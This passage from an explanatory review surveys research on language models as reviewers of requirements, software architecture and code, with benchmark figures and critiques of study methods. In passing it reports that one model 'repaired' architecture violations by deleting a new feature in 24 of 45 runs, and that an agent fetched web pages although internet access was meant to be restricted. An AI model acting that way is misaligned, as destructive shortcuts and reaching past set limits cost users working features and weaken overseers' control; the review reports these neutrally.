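| Appropriate | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Necessary | 1 | 100% | 17% |

*Median rates over 100 runs of Claude Opus 4.7, from Shefa and colleagues; the counts follow from the rates.*

In the paper, Opus 4.7 almost always missed problems of necessity and correctness. The necessity result comes from a single requirement, whose problem the model missed 100 times. This shows that the model was consistent on that requirement, but it is weak evidence of how well the model judges necessity in general.

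The result for correctness is more solid. In a typical run, Opus 4.7 found one of the nine problems, even though it had the project description to compare the requirements with. But it is odd that nine of the 13 requirements were labelled incorrect, because independent developers had built solutions from this set and NASA experts had verified them. The faults may have been subtle, or the labels strict. No other expert took the same test, so it is unclear how many of the nine a person outside the team would have found.

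The prompt probably explains the conformity results. The models had to check whether each requirement followed "an approved standard pattern and style guide", but the prompt didn't include one, so they had to guess which pattern the experts had in mind.

The models' reports were much more reliable on the students' requirements. GPT-5's were right 97% of the time, compared with 39% on the space set. Shefa and colleagues suggest that models do better when problems are obvious. That may be true, but the experts also found far more problems in them. The published rates imply that the experts marked a problem in more than half of all the boxes, so even a careless reviewer would often have been right.

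Both sets describe physical devices, so a reviewer must consider mechanics and manufacturing as well as logic. Models may well do better on ordinary business software, which is closer to what most people write about online. Shefa and colleagues also regard their results as a lower bound, because better prompts or worked examples could improve them.

### User stories and a codebook

*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, July 2025) was much more favourable to models, although the models were older. The study used 153 user stories about software for running a summer camp. User stories are short requirements of the form "As a parent, I want to enroll my children so that they can attend camp." Of the 153, 53 came from an existing dataset, students wrote 50, and GPT-3.5 wrote 50.

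Three of the researchers rated each story "unacceptable", "acceptable" or "good" on five criteria: whether the feature is specific, whether the reason for it is clear, whether the story describes a problem instead of a solution, whether the language is clear, and whether the story contradicts itself. They then settled their disagreements and collected their rules in a codebook. For the clarity of the reason, for example, a story is good if it states the reason with a phrase such as "so that", acceptable if it only implies one, and unacceptable if it gives none.

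With the full codebook, Claude 3 Opus agreed with the final labels at a kappa of 0.87, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.84 and Llama 3.1 405B at 0.83. The weakest of the ten models, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.62. Pairs of human raters averaged between 0.74 and 0.78 before their discussion. For both people and models, a disagreement counted only if one side called a story unacceptable and the other didn't.

The comparison favours the models, so it doesn't quite show that the best ones were as good as people. The models had a codebook that was developed after the people made their ratings, from discussions of these same 153 stories. The models were also scored against the agreed labels, while the people were scored against each other. A fairer test would have the models and a fourth person use the codebook to rate new stories.

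Including the codebook in the prompt made little difference. Claude 3 Opus had a kappa of 0.81 without it. GPT-4 did better with a short version (0.85) than with the full one (0.78), and two of the smaller models didn't benefit. So the codebook can explain only a small part of the gap between this study and the one by Shefa and colleagues.

The choice of criteria explains more, because a rater can apply all five without knowing the customer. A search for "so that" would find some of the stated reasons, and nobody checked whether a stated reason was the customer's real one. The five criteria did not include necessity or correctness, where Opus 4.7 did worst.

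This can't be the whole explanation either, because clear language is close to INCOSE's "unambiguous". Claude 3 Opus had a kappa of 0.92 on clear language, while Opus 4.7's typical results on ambiguity in the space set work out to a kappa of about 0.16. The second figure is very rough because it comes from just 13 requirements, but the gap is huge, and it is hard to believe that a model released two years later is so much worse at spotting unclear English.

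The rest of the difference probably comes from the human labels. The raters of the camp stories had turned their judgments into rules that a stranger could follow, while the space experts worked from one-sentence definitions and long experience that the models had no access to. The camp stories also varied a lot in quality, which made them easier to sort than 13 requirements from one contest. When Claude 3 Opus later rated a much larger collection, it found at least one unacceptable fault in 77% of GPT-3.5's stories and in 9% of those from the existing dataset.

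### When people can't agree either

*DeepQuali* (Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on real projects at two small German companies. At each company, two engineers rated five user stories from 1 to 4 on the criteria in INVEST, a common checklist (independent, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable), and on whether they were ready to implement. The engineers rated three or four statements for each criterion. The model's prompt named the INVEST criteria but didn't define them.

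GPT-4o gave user stories exactly the same rating as an engineer in about 41% of cases. Three of the four engineers never gave a story the same testability rating as the model, and the engineers were mostly stricter. The model was stricter on size, and it tended to take a list of acceptance criteria as a sign that a story should be split, whereas the companies wrote such lists routinely.

However, the engineers didn't agree much with each other. The correlation between their ratings (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same ranking) was 0.36 at one company and 0.46 at the other. Whether a story is "estimable" depends on who estimates it, so there may be no single answer for a model to find. The engineers also pointed out that judging whether a story is independent makes little sense without seeing the other stories in the project.

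They complained that the model seemed to "search" for problems, because it sometimes gave less than the top score for readiness without finding any fault. Three of the four still gave its INVEST ratings a median accuracy score of 3 or 4 out of 4, after the tool's developer had walked them through the ratings and explanations. This suggests that people can accept a rating they would not have given themselves.

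Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*, measured this effect earlier with the outdated Llama 2. The model judged ten requirements it had written itself for a stopwatch app and 63 requirements for a smart home, each against the nine ISO characteristics. At least four people judged the same requirements, first independently and then after reading the model's verdict and explanation.

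Two later papers describe the results differently. Baltes and colleagues report moderate agreement on simple requirements and poor agreement on complex ones. Inthongsuk and colleagues write that the model found most of the issues but flagged too much. Both summaries are accurate for the independent judgments. They differ because the first describes agreement, measured by kappa, and the second describes detection and false alarms.

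| Project | Kappa | Flaws found | Flags that were right | Kappa after reading the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopwatch | 0.40 | 89% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Smart home | 0.05 | 74% | 13% | 0.22 |

*Llama 2 compared with the majority of human judges, from Lubos and colleagues.*

On the smart home project, Llama 2 was barely better than chance at finding flaws. It found 74% of them, but it rejected 342 of the 567 items (60%), and rejecting that many at random would have found about 60% of the flaws. It accepted only 2 of the 63 requirements as verifiable, while the people accepted 51.

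Agreement rose sharply after people read the model's answers, and they no longer recognised any of the flaws that Llama 2 had missed, 3 in the stopwatch project and 15 in the smart home. Some of these may have been undecided cases, which the study counted as flaws. Lubos and colleagues assume that the model helped people correct their mistakes, but its answers may instead have led them to drop valid objections. The study can't show which happened. A team that wants a person's independent opinion should get it before showing them the model's.

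The study also shows how much human standards vary. Its participants accepted all 63 smart home requirements as correct, whereas the space experts rejected nine of 13. The two groups judged different requirements, but a model's detection rate still depends on how strict the human labelers are.

### Conflicts and omissions in a whole set

In all these studies, the models judged requirements one at a time, so the studies didn't test whether models can find conflicts between requirements. For example, one requirement might be that the system shall delete all data about an account after two years of inactivity, and another that it shall keep invoices for seven years. Both are clear and verifiable, but the system can't meet both.

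Researchers have tested models less thoroughly on this kind of problem. Shefa and colleagues describe an early experiment by Fantechi and others (2023), in which ChatGPT was useful on small sets of requirements but did not outperform expert review. Mahbub and others (2024) found that 41% to 61% of the ambiguities, conflicts and inconsistencies GPT-4 reported were real, depending on the case. Melo (2026) combined language models with a method that groups similar requirements, which helped a large project find redundant ones.

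Conflict detection usually compares requirements in pairs. *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026) gives a small model an "anchor" requirement and a candidate, and the model labels the pair "conflict" or "neutral" and states its confidence. In that paper, two requirements conflict if the system can't satisfy both. *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers any case where fulfilling one requirement restricts the other. A requirement to encrypt all messages and a limit on response time might conflict only under the broader definition, so detection rates based on the two definitions aren't comparable.

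Comparing requirements in pairs has two limits. First, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 1,953 for 63 requirements to almost half a million for 1,000. With that many pairs, even a low false alarm rate would make the real conflicts hard to find. Second, some conflicts involve more than two requirements. Suppose the system must email owners on the day their account becomes inactive, must delete inactive accounts within 30 days, and must not delete an account within 60 days of emailing its owner. The system can meet any two of these requirements, but not all three.

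Omissions are even harder to judge because there is no sentence to examine. One approach is to check the requirements against a list of topics they usually cover, such as NASA's checklist, which includes performance, interfaces, training, safety and security. A model can go through such a list, which human reviewers may find tedious, but a general list won't include product-specific items such as gift cards. Quattrocchi and colleagues cite an approach by Luitel and others in which BERT, an early language model, predicts keywords and concepts that may be missing from the text.

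A team can also have a model write its own requirements and see what the team's version lacks. Quattrocchi and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they ran a related experiment in which thirty copies of each model interviewed another copy playing the customer and then wrote user stories for the summer camp. The stories by Claude 3 Opus covered 96% of the 53 stories in the existing dataset, while those by 30 students who had interviewed a human customer covered 53%. The comparison used an automatic measure of similarity, and with a stricter threshold the figures fell to 85% and 15%.

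That is impressive, but the model playing the customer had the 53 stories in its prompt and could pass them on more completely than a person would in two short interviews. A real customer may not think to mention the gift cards. The models' lists also resembled each other much more than the students' did. On average, 55% of the stories in one Claude 3 Opus list had no close match in another, compared with 99% for the students. A second list from the same model is therefore less likely than one from another student to add an unusual requirement that everyone else missed.

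## What can models judge in software architecture?

A reviewer can ask several different questions about an architecture. In the account deletion example, a reviewer could check whether the code follows the team's recorded decision that each service keeps its data private. They could ask whether a new engineer could learn from the architecture document which service owns which table. Or they could judge whether one nightly deletion job suits a company that wants fast deletion, independent teams and uninterrupted billing. A reviewer can settle only the first question from the code, and not always.

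There is little research on how well language models judge software architecture. For *Software Architecture Meets LLMs*, Schmid, Hey and colleagues (2025) searched 25 leading journals and conferences up to March 2025. They found 18 articles on language models and architecture, none of which evaluated the quality of an architecture or checked whether code conformed to one. Of the 14 that applied models to architecture tasks, five did not compare them with any other method.

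Newer benchmarks fill little of the gap. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) gave 11 models 2,154 multiple-choice questions about architecture, which test knowledge rather than the ability to review a design. *ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still describes architecture tasks as underspecified and hard to compare across models. The 65 practitioners surveyed in *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) were more optimistic. They rated early detection of design flaws among the main benefits of using models, but their ratings don't measure how many flaws models detect.

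### Does the code follow the decision?

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 980 architecture decision records from 109 GitHub projects, each with more than 28,000 lines of code. Some records contained more than one decision, so the final set had 1,317 decisions.

For each decision, a search program picked the five code snippets whose meaning seemed closest to it. The model Marco-o1 received the record and the snippets and answered "compliant", "not compliant" or "code is insufficient to answer". Three other models, Mistral NeMo, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, received the same material along with Marco-o1's answer and reasons, and gave their own answers. Human experts then checked a random sample of 305 decisions.

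The four models agreed with each other at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72. Measured against the experts' labels, Marco-o1 was right 91% of the time, Qwen3 90%, Mistral NeMo 85% and Llama 3.1 83%. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 59%. The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct all of Marco-o1's answers:

| Experts' label | Model: compliant | Model: not compliant | Model: code insufficient |
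|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant (179) | 179 | 0 | 0 |
| Not compliant (65) | 5 | 57 | 3 |
| Code insufficient (61) | 15 | 4 | 42 |

*Marco-o1's answers on 305 decisions, derived from the rates in Su and colleagues.*

Marco-o1 detected 88% of the violations, and 93% of the violations it reported were real according to the experts. Its main weakness was wrongly approving decisions, which it did 20 times. In 15 of those cases, the code couldn't show whether the team had followed the decision. A decision to hold a monthly design review, for example, can't be checked in the code. Llama 3.1 recognised 56 of the 61 decisions that the code couldn't settle, but it also labelled 41 decisions undecidable when the code could settle them.

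These results are impressive for models with only 7 to 15 billion parameters, but it is less clear what they measure. Marco-o1 was instructed to answer "not compliant" if the code contradicted the decision or if no snippet showed any trace of it. If the search returns five irrelevant snippets, the model can therefore report a violation of a decision that the team follows carefully. It can also miss a real violation if the search finds the services' tidy interfaces but not the nightly job that bypasses them.

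The experts reviewed the same input as the models, so they may not have noticed such failures. The 91% is good evidence that Marco-o1 can interpret five snippets, and much weaker evidence that it can tell whether a whole project follows its decisions. The experts also saw Marco-o1's reasoning and the other models' verdicts, which may have biased their labels towards the models'. The kappa of 0.72 has a similar problem, because the three validators had already seen Marco-o1's conclusion.

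Some of the violations may not be real. Su and colleagues counted decisions marked "proposed" or "WIP" as accepted, so code could fail the check because the team hadn't carried out the decision yet.

The models misjudged 92 of the 305 decisions, a count that apparently includes every decision at least one model got wrong. Of these, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as using Docker or Terraform. Another 24 stated broad principles without concrete requirements, and 16 depended on how several modules interact. The rest involved complicated conditions or circumstances outside the code.

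Su and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with deployment decisions. But they collected only source code files, such as .py and .java, so they may not have given the models the deployment settings. They also report the share of errors that involved deployment decisions, not how often the models misjudged those decisions. That share could be large just because deployment decisions were common in the sample.

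### Would a better model solve this?

A current coding agent can search a repository itself, which should reduce the problem of missing snippets, but it may still not know the architecture rule. In Wynter's repair experiment, models that did poorly on architecture rules without help still fixed defects visible in the code in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. On the architecture rules, Claude Fable 5.1, the largest model, succeeded in 13 of 45 runs and deleted the new feature in 24. It may have recognised a problem in some of those 24 runs, but deleting the feature is not an acceptable repair.

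The rule often exists only in an old discussion. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the web framework Django that produced duplicate results. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro fixed it with a database command called "distinct", and the fix passed every test. Django's developers had once accepted the same fix, then reverted it because it didn't work properly with the PostgreSQL database. A reviewer who didn't know that history would probably approve the fix again.

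Yu and colleagues extracted 1,787 design constraints from code reviews and linked them to 495 issues in six projects. A panel of three models judged whether new fixes satisfied the constraints. Fewer than half of the fixes that passed the tests met all their design constraints, according to the panel.

Human experts agreed with the panel 80.8% of the time. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.79, which looks too high because it would imply chance agreement of about 7%. Two raters who choose among three answers in the same proportions agree by chance at least a third of the time.

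Even a written rule may not match the code. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which, taken from the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Such rules often describe the architecture the team wants rather than the one it has. When a model finds a mismatch, the team therefore has to decide whether to change the code now, schedule the change for later or correct the rule.

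Ghimire and Damian used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate each rule into a form that an ordinary program could check, and a person reviewed every translation. This approach is attractive because the program gives the same answer every time, but the translation can be wrong. Of the 51 rules that the program flagged as broken from the start, 15 were false alarms because the translation didn't match the original sentence.

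Some rules cannot be translated at all. *ContextCov* (2026), a tool that enforces such instruction files, uses a program to check imports and file locations, and a model to check rules about intent. A component breaks a rule of the second kind when it reads and writes another component's stored data directly instead of going through a proper interface, as the nightly deletion job does.

### Is the document adequate?

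*Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel, 2026) compared models with two software architects as evaluators of architecture documents. The documents came from two open-source projects on a German marketplace where municipalities choose software. The architects and a tool built on Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 rated 25 statements about the documents from 0 to 4. One statement was that the document presents and justifies the key design decisions.

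The first project had extensive documentation in 266 files, and the tool's ratings differed from the architects' average by 27%. The second project had only 11 pages of text with some images. There, the tool's ratings differed by 43%, its three runs were less consistent, and it gave no result for three statements. Elberzhager and colleagues conclude that models agree more closely with architects when the documents are better.

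Simple baselines make the result less impressive. Two people choosing ratings at random would differ by 40% of the scale on average, so the tool did no better than guessing on the thin documentation. If the architects had used all five ratings equally often, a reviewer that always answered 2 would have been off by 30% on average, which is almost as accurate as the tool was on the good documentation.

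With only two projects, it is also impossible to separate document quality from the other differences between them. The tool rated each file separately and then combined the scores, which makes it hard to recognise an explanation spread over several files. But if the pattern is real, it is a problem, because teams with poor documents need a reliable review most.

The models in that study are old, and the tool's developers have since replaced them. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, ran a newer and larger test with Claude Opus. He planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. Three were visible in the document itself, such as a list of twelve events next to a claim that the system emits ten. Another three left out a decision that had been agreed on, and the last three contradicted an agreement made elsewhere. For example, one document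 let a chat command expire after five minutes although the developer had asked for 60 seconds.

The model reviewed each document three times by itself and three times with a scripted conversation that contained the agreements.

| Type of defect | Found from the document alone | Found with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document | 88% | 87% |
| Agreed decision left out | 62% | 95% |
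| Conflict with an agreement made elsewhere | 0.2% | 98% |

*Share of planted defects that Claude Opus reported, from Farrag.*

The 0.2% is low partly because Farrag discarded any conflict that a model could detect without the conversation. The results for the 141 omitted decisions are more informative. Without the conversation, the model found 79 of them in all three runs and 43 in none, so repeating the review would recover few of the missing ones, while giving the model the agreements helped far more. A more elaborate process didn't help. Google's five-stage review tool, also running on Claude Opus and reading only the document, took about nine minutes instead of two and found 79% of the visible defects and 54% of the omissions.

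Real defects seem harder to find. Farrag also used 11 old design documents, each with one mistake that its developers had later corrected. The four main set-ups found between 3 and 5 of the 11 mistakes. The sample is tiny, and the conversations in this part added no information, but the result is far below 88%. A model invented the planted defects, and models judged whether the reviews had found them, so the main results may overstate the reviewer's ability.

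A single review of the document alone also contained 23 findings on average, about 18 of which matched no planted defect. Some of the unmatched findings may be real problems in the original documents, but nobody checked, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

### Will the design meet its goals?

Elberzhager and colleagues, following a standard textbook, point out that an architecture can be suitable or unsuitable for a project, but not good or bad in itself. A company with three programmers might sensibly choose the shared nightly job because it is quick to build and easy to inspect. A company with a separate team for each service might prefer to have every service delete its own data, even though an account would be left half deleted if one service failed. Competent architects can disagree about this design if they rank the goals differently or expect different changes, so there is no single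 right answer to score a model against.

Architects have developed systematic methods for making such judgments. One, the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM), mainly examines how easy a system is to change. The architects first present the design. Then the stakeholders, such as the people who will use, run or pay for the system, list possible future uses or changes, called scenarios.

The evaluators sort these into direct scenarios, which the design already supports, and indirect ones, which would require changing it. For each indirect scenario, they identify the affected parts and estimate the effort. They then look for parts that several scenarios would affect, weigh these against the business goals and recommend improvements. If the tax office required companies to keep invoices for longer, the team might have to change both billing and the nightly job. If a redesign of the messages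 database also affected the nightly job, the evaluators would mark that job as a weak point.

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) extends this approach to several competing qualities, such as speed, security and availability:

1. The decision-makers explain the business goals, and the architects describe the design and the reasons for it.
2. The participants build a utility tree, which divides broad goals into qualities and then into concrete scenarios. "Billing must be available" might become "customers can pay while the deletion job is running". They rate each scenario by its importance and by how difficult it is to achieve.
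3. Stakeholders add further scenarios, covering normal use, growth and extreme conditions.
4. The evaluators examine how the design handles the scenarios. They record risks, decisions that appear safe, sensitivity points and trade-off points.

A sensitivity point is a design decision that affects whether the system can satisfy a particular scenario. A trade-off point is a decision that improves some qualities and worsens others. The number of accounts the job deletes in one transaction is both, because larger batches may finish sooner but can lock the billing tables for longer.

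Models readily produce lists of architectural trade-offs. In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (2025), Microsoft Copilot identified more trade-offs than the student groups did in every case. But a longer list is better only if the extra items are correct and important.

*Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan, 2026) automates both methods with four model agents. A "customer" supplies information about the system, a "manager" turns business goals into scenarios, an "architect" analyses the design, and an "evaluation team" writes up the risks. The agents work on a shared file and can reject each other's proposals. For instance, if the manager proposes updates with no downtime, the architect checks whether the design allows them.

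The researchers ran the system on 39 published case studies, 18 using ATAM and 21 using SAAM. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.2, and two of the researchers rated the resulting reports from 1 to 5. The abstract reports scores of 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, but these are the best scores from different models on different methods. Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.5 for relevance and 3.5 for completeness on ATAM. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 3.9 for both completeness and relevance on SAAM, and 3.0 for conciseness. No model scored above 3.6 for completeness on ATAM.

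Relevance ratings can't show how many risks the agents missed. Suppose a human team recorded ten serious risks, and the agents listed thirty relevant points that included only six of them. The agents' report could still earn an excellent relevance score despite missing four of the risks. The completeness rating comes closer to measuring missed risks because it covers the risks in the original study, but it is still an overall impression rather than a count. The raters had also built the system, and they didn't rate the original human reports on the same scale.

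Gemini 3 Flash also rated the reports as an automatic judge, but its ratings were no substitute for those of the human raters. On the relevance of the SAAM reports, it reversed the human raters' ranking of the three models, placing Claude 4.5 Sonnet first instead of last.

The models may also have seen the findings in training, because the case studies are published papers. Kakran and colleagues kept the findings out of the input, but a model could still reproduce them from training. The agents' reports shared few words with the originals, but this is only weak evidence against prior exposure, because a model can reword a risk it learned in training.

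The input also made the task easier. The agents were given tidy summaries drawn from papers whose authors already knew the evaluation results and had probably described the parts of the system that turned out to matter. Some ATAM inputs included candidate scenarios from the original study, and the agents did better on those inputs. Kakran and colleagues acknowledge that the results are probably a best case.

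The agents took between two and seven minutes on average and cost at most about $0.40 per run, while a traditional ATAM takes three to four person-weeks. The agents listed minor problems alongside critical ones, and their times don't include the work an architect still has to do to remove the unimportant items, correct the priorities and write the recommendations. The simulated customer can't reveal anything that is missing from the documents, whereas in a real evaluation someone from billing might be the first to mention the invoices for the tax office.

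A better test would use unpublished evaluations and count how many of the experts' risks the agents find, much as *SLR-Eval* does with its yes-or-no criteria for design proposals. Independent architects would also need to judge any risks the agents raise that the experts did not. In the case study of Wargame 2000, a missile defence simulation, Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised a concern about the time and cost of realistic simulations that the original evaluation had not mentioned. Kakran and colleagues count this as a success, and it may well be one, but the original evaluators might have considered the point and decided that it didn't matter.

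## How many known bugs do model reviewers find in code?

A bug that has been fixed is easier to agree on than a design mistake. Researchers can test a model by checking whether it notices the bug in the pull request that contained it. One such test reported in October 2026 that the best model found 72% of the bugs, while similar-looking studies from the same year reported 33%, 32% and 4%. The studies tested different models and used different criteria for what a reviewer should have found.

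### From a fixed bug to a test

The 72% comes from CRBugBench, which Yang, He and colleagues (2026) presented in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* It contains 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at one large company. Human reviewers pointed out half of the open-source bugs before the pull requests were merged. The other half got past review and were reported and fixed later.

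Comments about bugs are rare. The researchers sampled 8,639 discussions from human reviews, after removing obvious noise such as bot comments. A model classified 865 of them (10%) as being about a real bug. The rest were about style, naming, tests and similar matters.

For bugs that people found later, the researchers first had to find the pull request that had introduced each one. Like Pereira and colleagues, they traced the repaired lines back through the project's history. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller proposed this method, called SZZ, in 2005, according to *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021). If a programmer repairs the account deletion function by replacing the date of last sign-in with the date of last activity, the history shows which pull request added the old line, and that pull request is used as the test case.

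*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) points out that SZZ can't trace a fix that removes no lines. If the programmer forgot to exempt accounts with a gift card balance, the fix may only add the exemption, leaving no old line to look up. Benchmarks that rely on SZZ therefore probably contain too few bugs caused by missing code.

SZZ also often picks the wrong change. Yang and colleagues kept the 12 best-traced bugs from each project and had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the traced change had introduced the bug. Only 736 of 1,168 passed. After further screening, they inspected 40 finished tasks from both halves and found that 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have detected.

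In each task, the reviewing agent gets the project as it was before the change, and the pull request's title, description and changed lines. It can search the files and run code, but it is not told that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most serious first. Three other models then compare the findings with the original bug report and decide by majority vote whether any finding describes the same bug. These models agreed closely with people on a sample of 40. The main score is the share of tasks in which one of the first five findings describes the bug.

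### What the agents found

| Model | Bugs found in review | Bugs found later | Average | Average, first finding only | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 72% | 42% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 58% | 39% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 57% | 37% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% | 56% | 37% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
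| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 48% | 56% | 36% | 2.4 | $2.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65% | 45% | 55% | 39% | 2.8 | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 45% | 54% | 36% | 2.5 | $1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 48% | 36% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 33% | 44% | 30% | 3.1 | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 33% | 25% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

*Share of known open-source bugs that each model named in its first five findings, from Yang and colleagues; the averages across the two halves follow from their figures.*

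Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that people found later. Every model did worse on the bugs found later, as one would expect given that at least one review had already missed them.

The improvement is smaller if only the first finding counts, with Opus 5 scoring 42% and Opus 4.6 scoring 36%. Opus 5 is clearly a better reviewer, but it also reports almost three times as many findings, which gives it more chances to name the bug. The benchmark doesn't record how many of the extra findings are right, so it can't show whether a team is better off with them.

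Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and Opus 5 together catch 82.1%. We can learn little about human reviewers from these figures, because people scored 50% only as a result of the researchers taking half of the bugs from human reviews. The 82.1% is the average of 100% for that half and Opus 5's 64.2% for the other. Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but found almost two thirds of those they had missed, which suggests that people and models complement each other. People were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

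On the company's code, detection fell by up to 25.5 percentage points. In the company's code, 23% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source code, but this explains only a fifth of the gap. Company code may also require more specialised knowledge. The training data may also have included information about some of the open-source bugs, since the tasks go back to 2015 and the fixes are public. Yang and colleagues are certain that it didn't include the company's code, but they don't estimate how much difference that made. A business considering such a reviewer should probably expect results closer to those on the company's code.

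### Which bugs do the agents miss?

Yang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of different factors. Take a bug that an agent has a 50% chance of finding. Their estimates imply that this chance would change as follows:

| If, other things being equal, | the chance becomes |
|---|---|
| the bug is visible in the changed lines | 72% |
| the bug is severe | 66% |
| the pull request mixes in one more kind of change, such as tests or settings | 44% |
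| the pull request is much larger (by one standard deviation) | 37% |
| the pull request fixes another bug instead of adding a feature | 34% |
| the bug affects ease of use instead of basic function | 31% |

*Calculated from the odds ratios in Yang and colleagues.*

The programming language and the size of the whole project made no detectable difference. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also reports the effect of large changes, in a separate dataset of reviews by 15 commercial tools. In pull requests of up to 50 lines, the tools flagged 60% of the problems that developers later fixed, compared with 26% in pull requests of 1,000 lines or more.

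When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across runs by the six large models, the agent opened that file in 96% of runs, reported some problem in it in 80%, and named the actual bug in 56%. Opus 5 named the bug in 75% of runs.

One reason may be that agents mostly read code and seldom run it. Reading and searching took up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8% (9.7% for Opus 5 and 6.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol). When Opus 5 did run code, it sometimes found bugs that the other models missed. For a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them and discovered that it worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested. (The researchers had restricted internet access, so the restriction evidently had gaps, although their audit of the logs found no cheating.)

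Agents can also rely on what the producer wrote about the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the faulty line as the standard for judging the rest of the file.

### What does extra effort buy?

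The cheapest improvement was to change the standard prompt, which tells the agent to report only important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked for a comprehensive list instead, Claude Opus 4.8 found 5.8 percentage points more of the bugs at 10% higher cost, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 5.3 points more at slightly lower cost. Opus 5's first five findings included no more of the bugs than before, perhaps because it was already thorough, and its lists grew from about six findings to ten.

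Merging five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised detection by 4.7 percentage points at 5.5 times the cost. Merging three reviews from different models worked no better than merging three from the same model. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna from the lowest to the highest setting increased its detection rate from about 36% to 57%, but at 23 times the cost. A team with a fixed budget would do better to change the prompt first, then consider whether a stronger model is worth the price.

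### Why does another benchmark report only a third?

CR-Bench-v2, which Pereira and colleagues published in November 2026, also tests whether reviewers notice bugs that people later fixed. The best reviewers found about 33% of the bugs in its 174 manually verified tasks. This result does not show that CRBugBench overstates detection rates by a factor of two.

One difference is that CR-Bench-v2 tested no model as recent as Opus 5. It tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. The set-up was also much simpler, as the model received only the description and the changed lines and couldn't open other files or run anything. Finally, all the bugs had escaped the original review, whereas half of those in CRBugBench's open-source tasks had not.

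Both benchmarks tested GPT-5 mini, so their results can be roughly compared. In CR-Bench-v2, it found 23% of the bugs in a single pass and 34% when it had to recheck its review for missed bugs. In CRBugBench, working as an agent with access to the whole project, it found 33% of the bugs that had escaped review. The projects and judges differ, so the close match between 34% and 33% may be partly luck. But Opus 5 found 64% of the same kind of bug, which suggests that the choice of models explains most of the gap between the two headline figures.

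The program around the model also affects how many bugs are found, sometimes more than the model does. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues built a review system with 11 specialised agents and ran it with three combinations of GPT and Claude models. Each combination found 48 known issues, about 35% of the total, but the issues differed between combinations. In a simpler system that made one pass over the changes, detection varied by 15 points between models. The researchers tentatively suggest that the first system's fixed way of retrieving code limited what any model could find.

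### Useful comments can miss the bug

CR-Bench-v2 also measures usefulness, the share of a reviewer's comments that either name the known bug or make some other valid point. A reviewer can score 100% on usefulness without finding any of the known bugs, for example if its only comment on each pull request is a sensible one about a variable name.

Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects. When GPT-5.2 reviewed its own work a second time, its comments were useful 89.8% of the time and it found 33.0% of the defects. GPT-5 mini found as many of the defects as GPT-5.2, but its comments were useful only 72.6% of the time. A team that chose by usefulness alone would prefer Gemini Code Assist to GPT-5 mini and catch about a quarter as many of the known defects.

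Usefulness scores also vary far more than detection rates depending on which model is the judge. Gemini Code Assist's usefulness score ranged from 58% to 98%, while its detection rate ranged only from 7.5% to 8.6%. The standard instructions were to count a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, so the usefulness scores are probably too high. With different instructions, GPT-5.4's usefulness score for the same GPT-5.2 comments fell from 99% to 35%.

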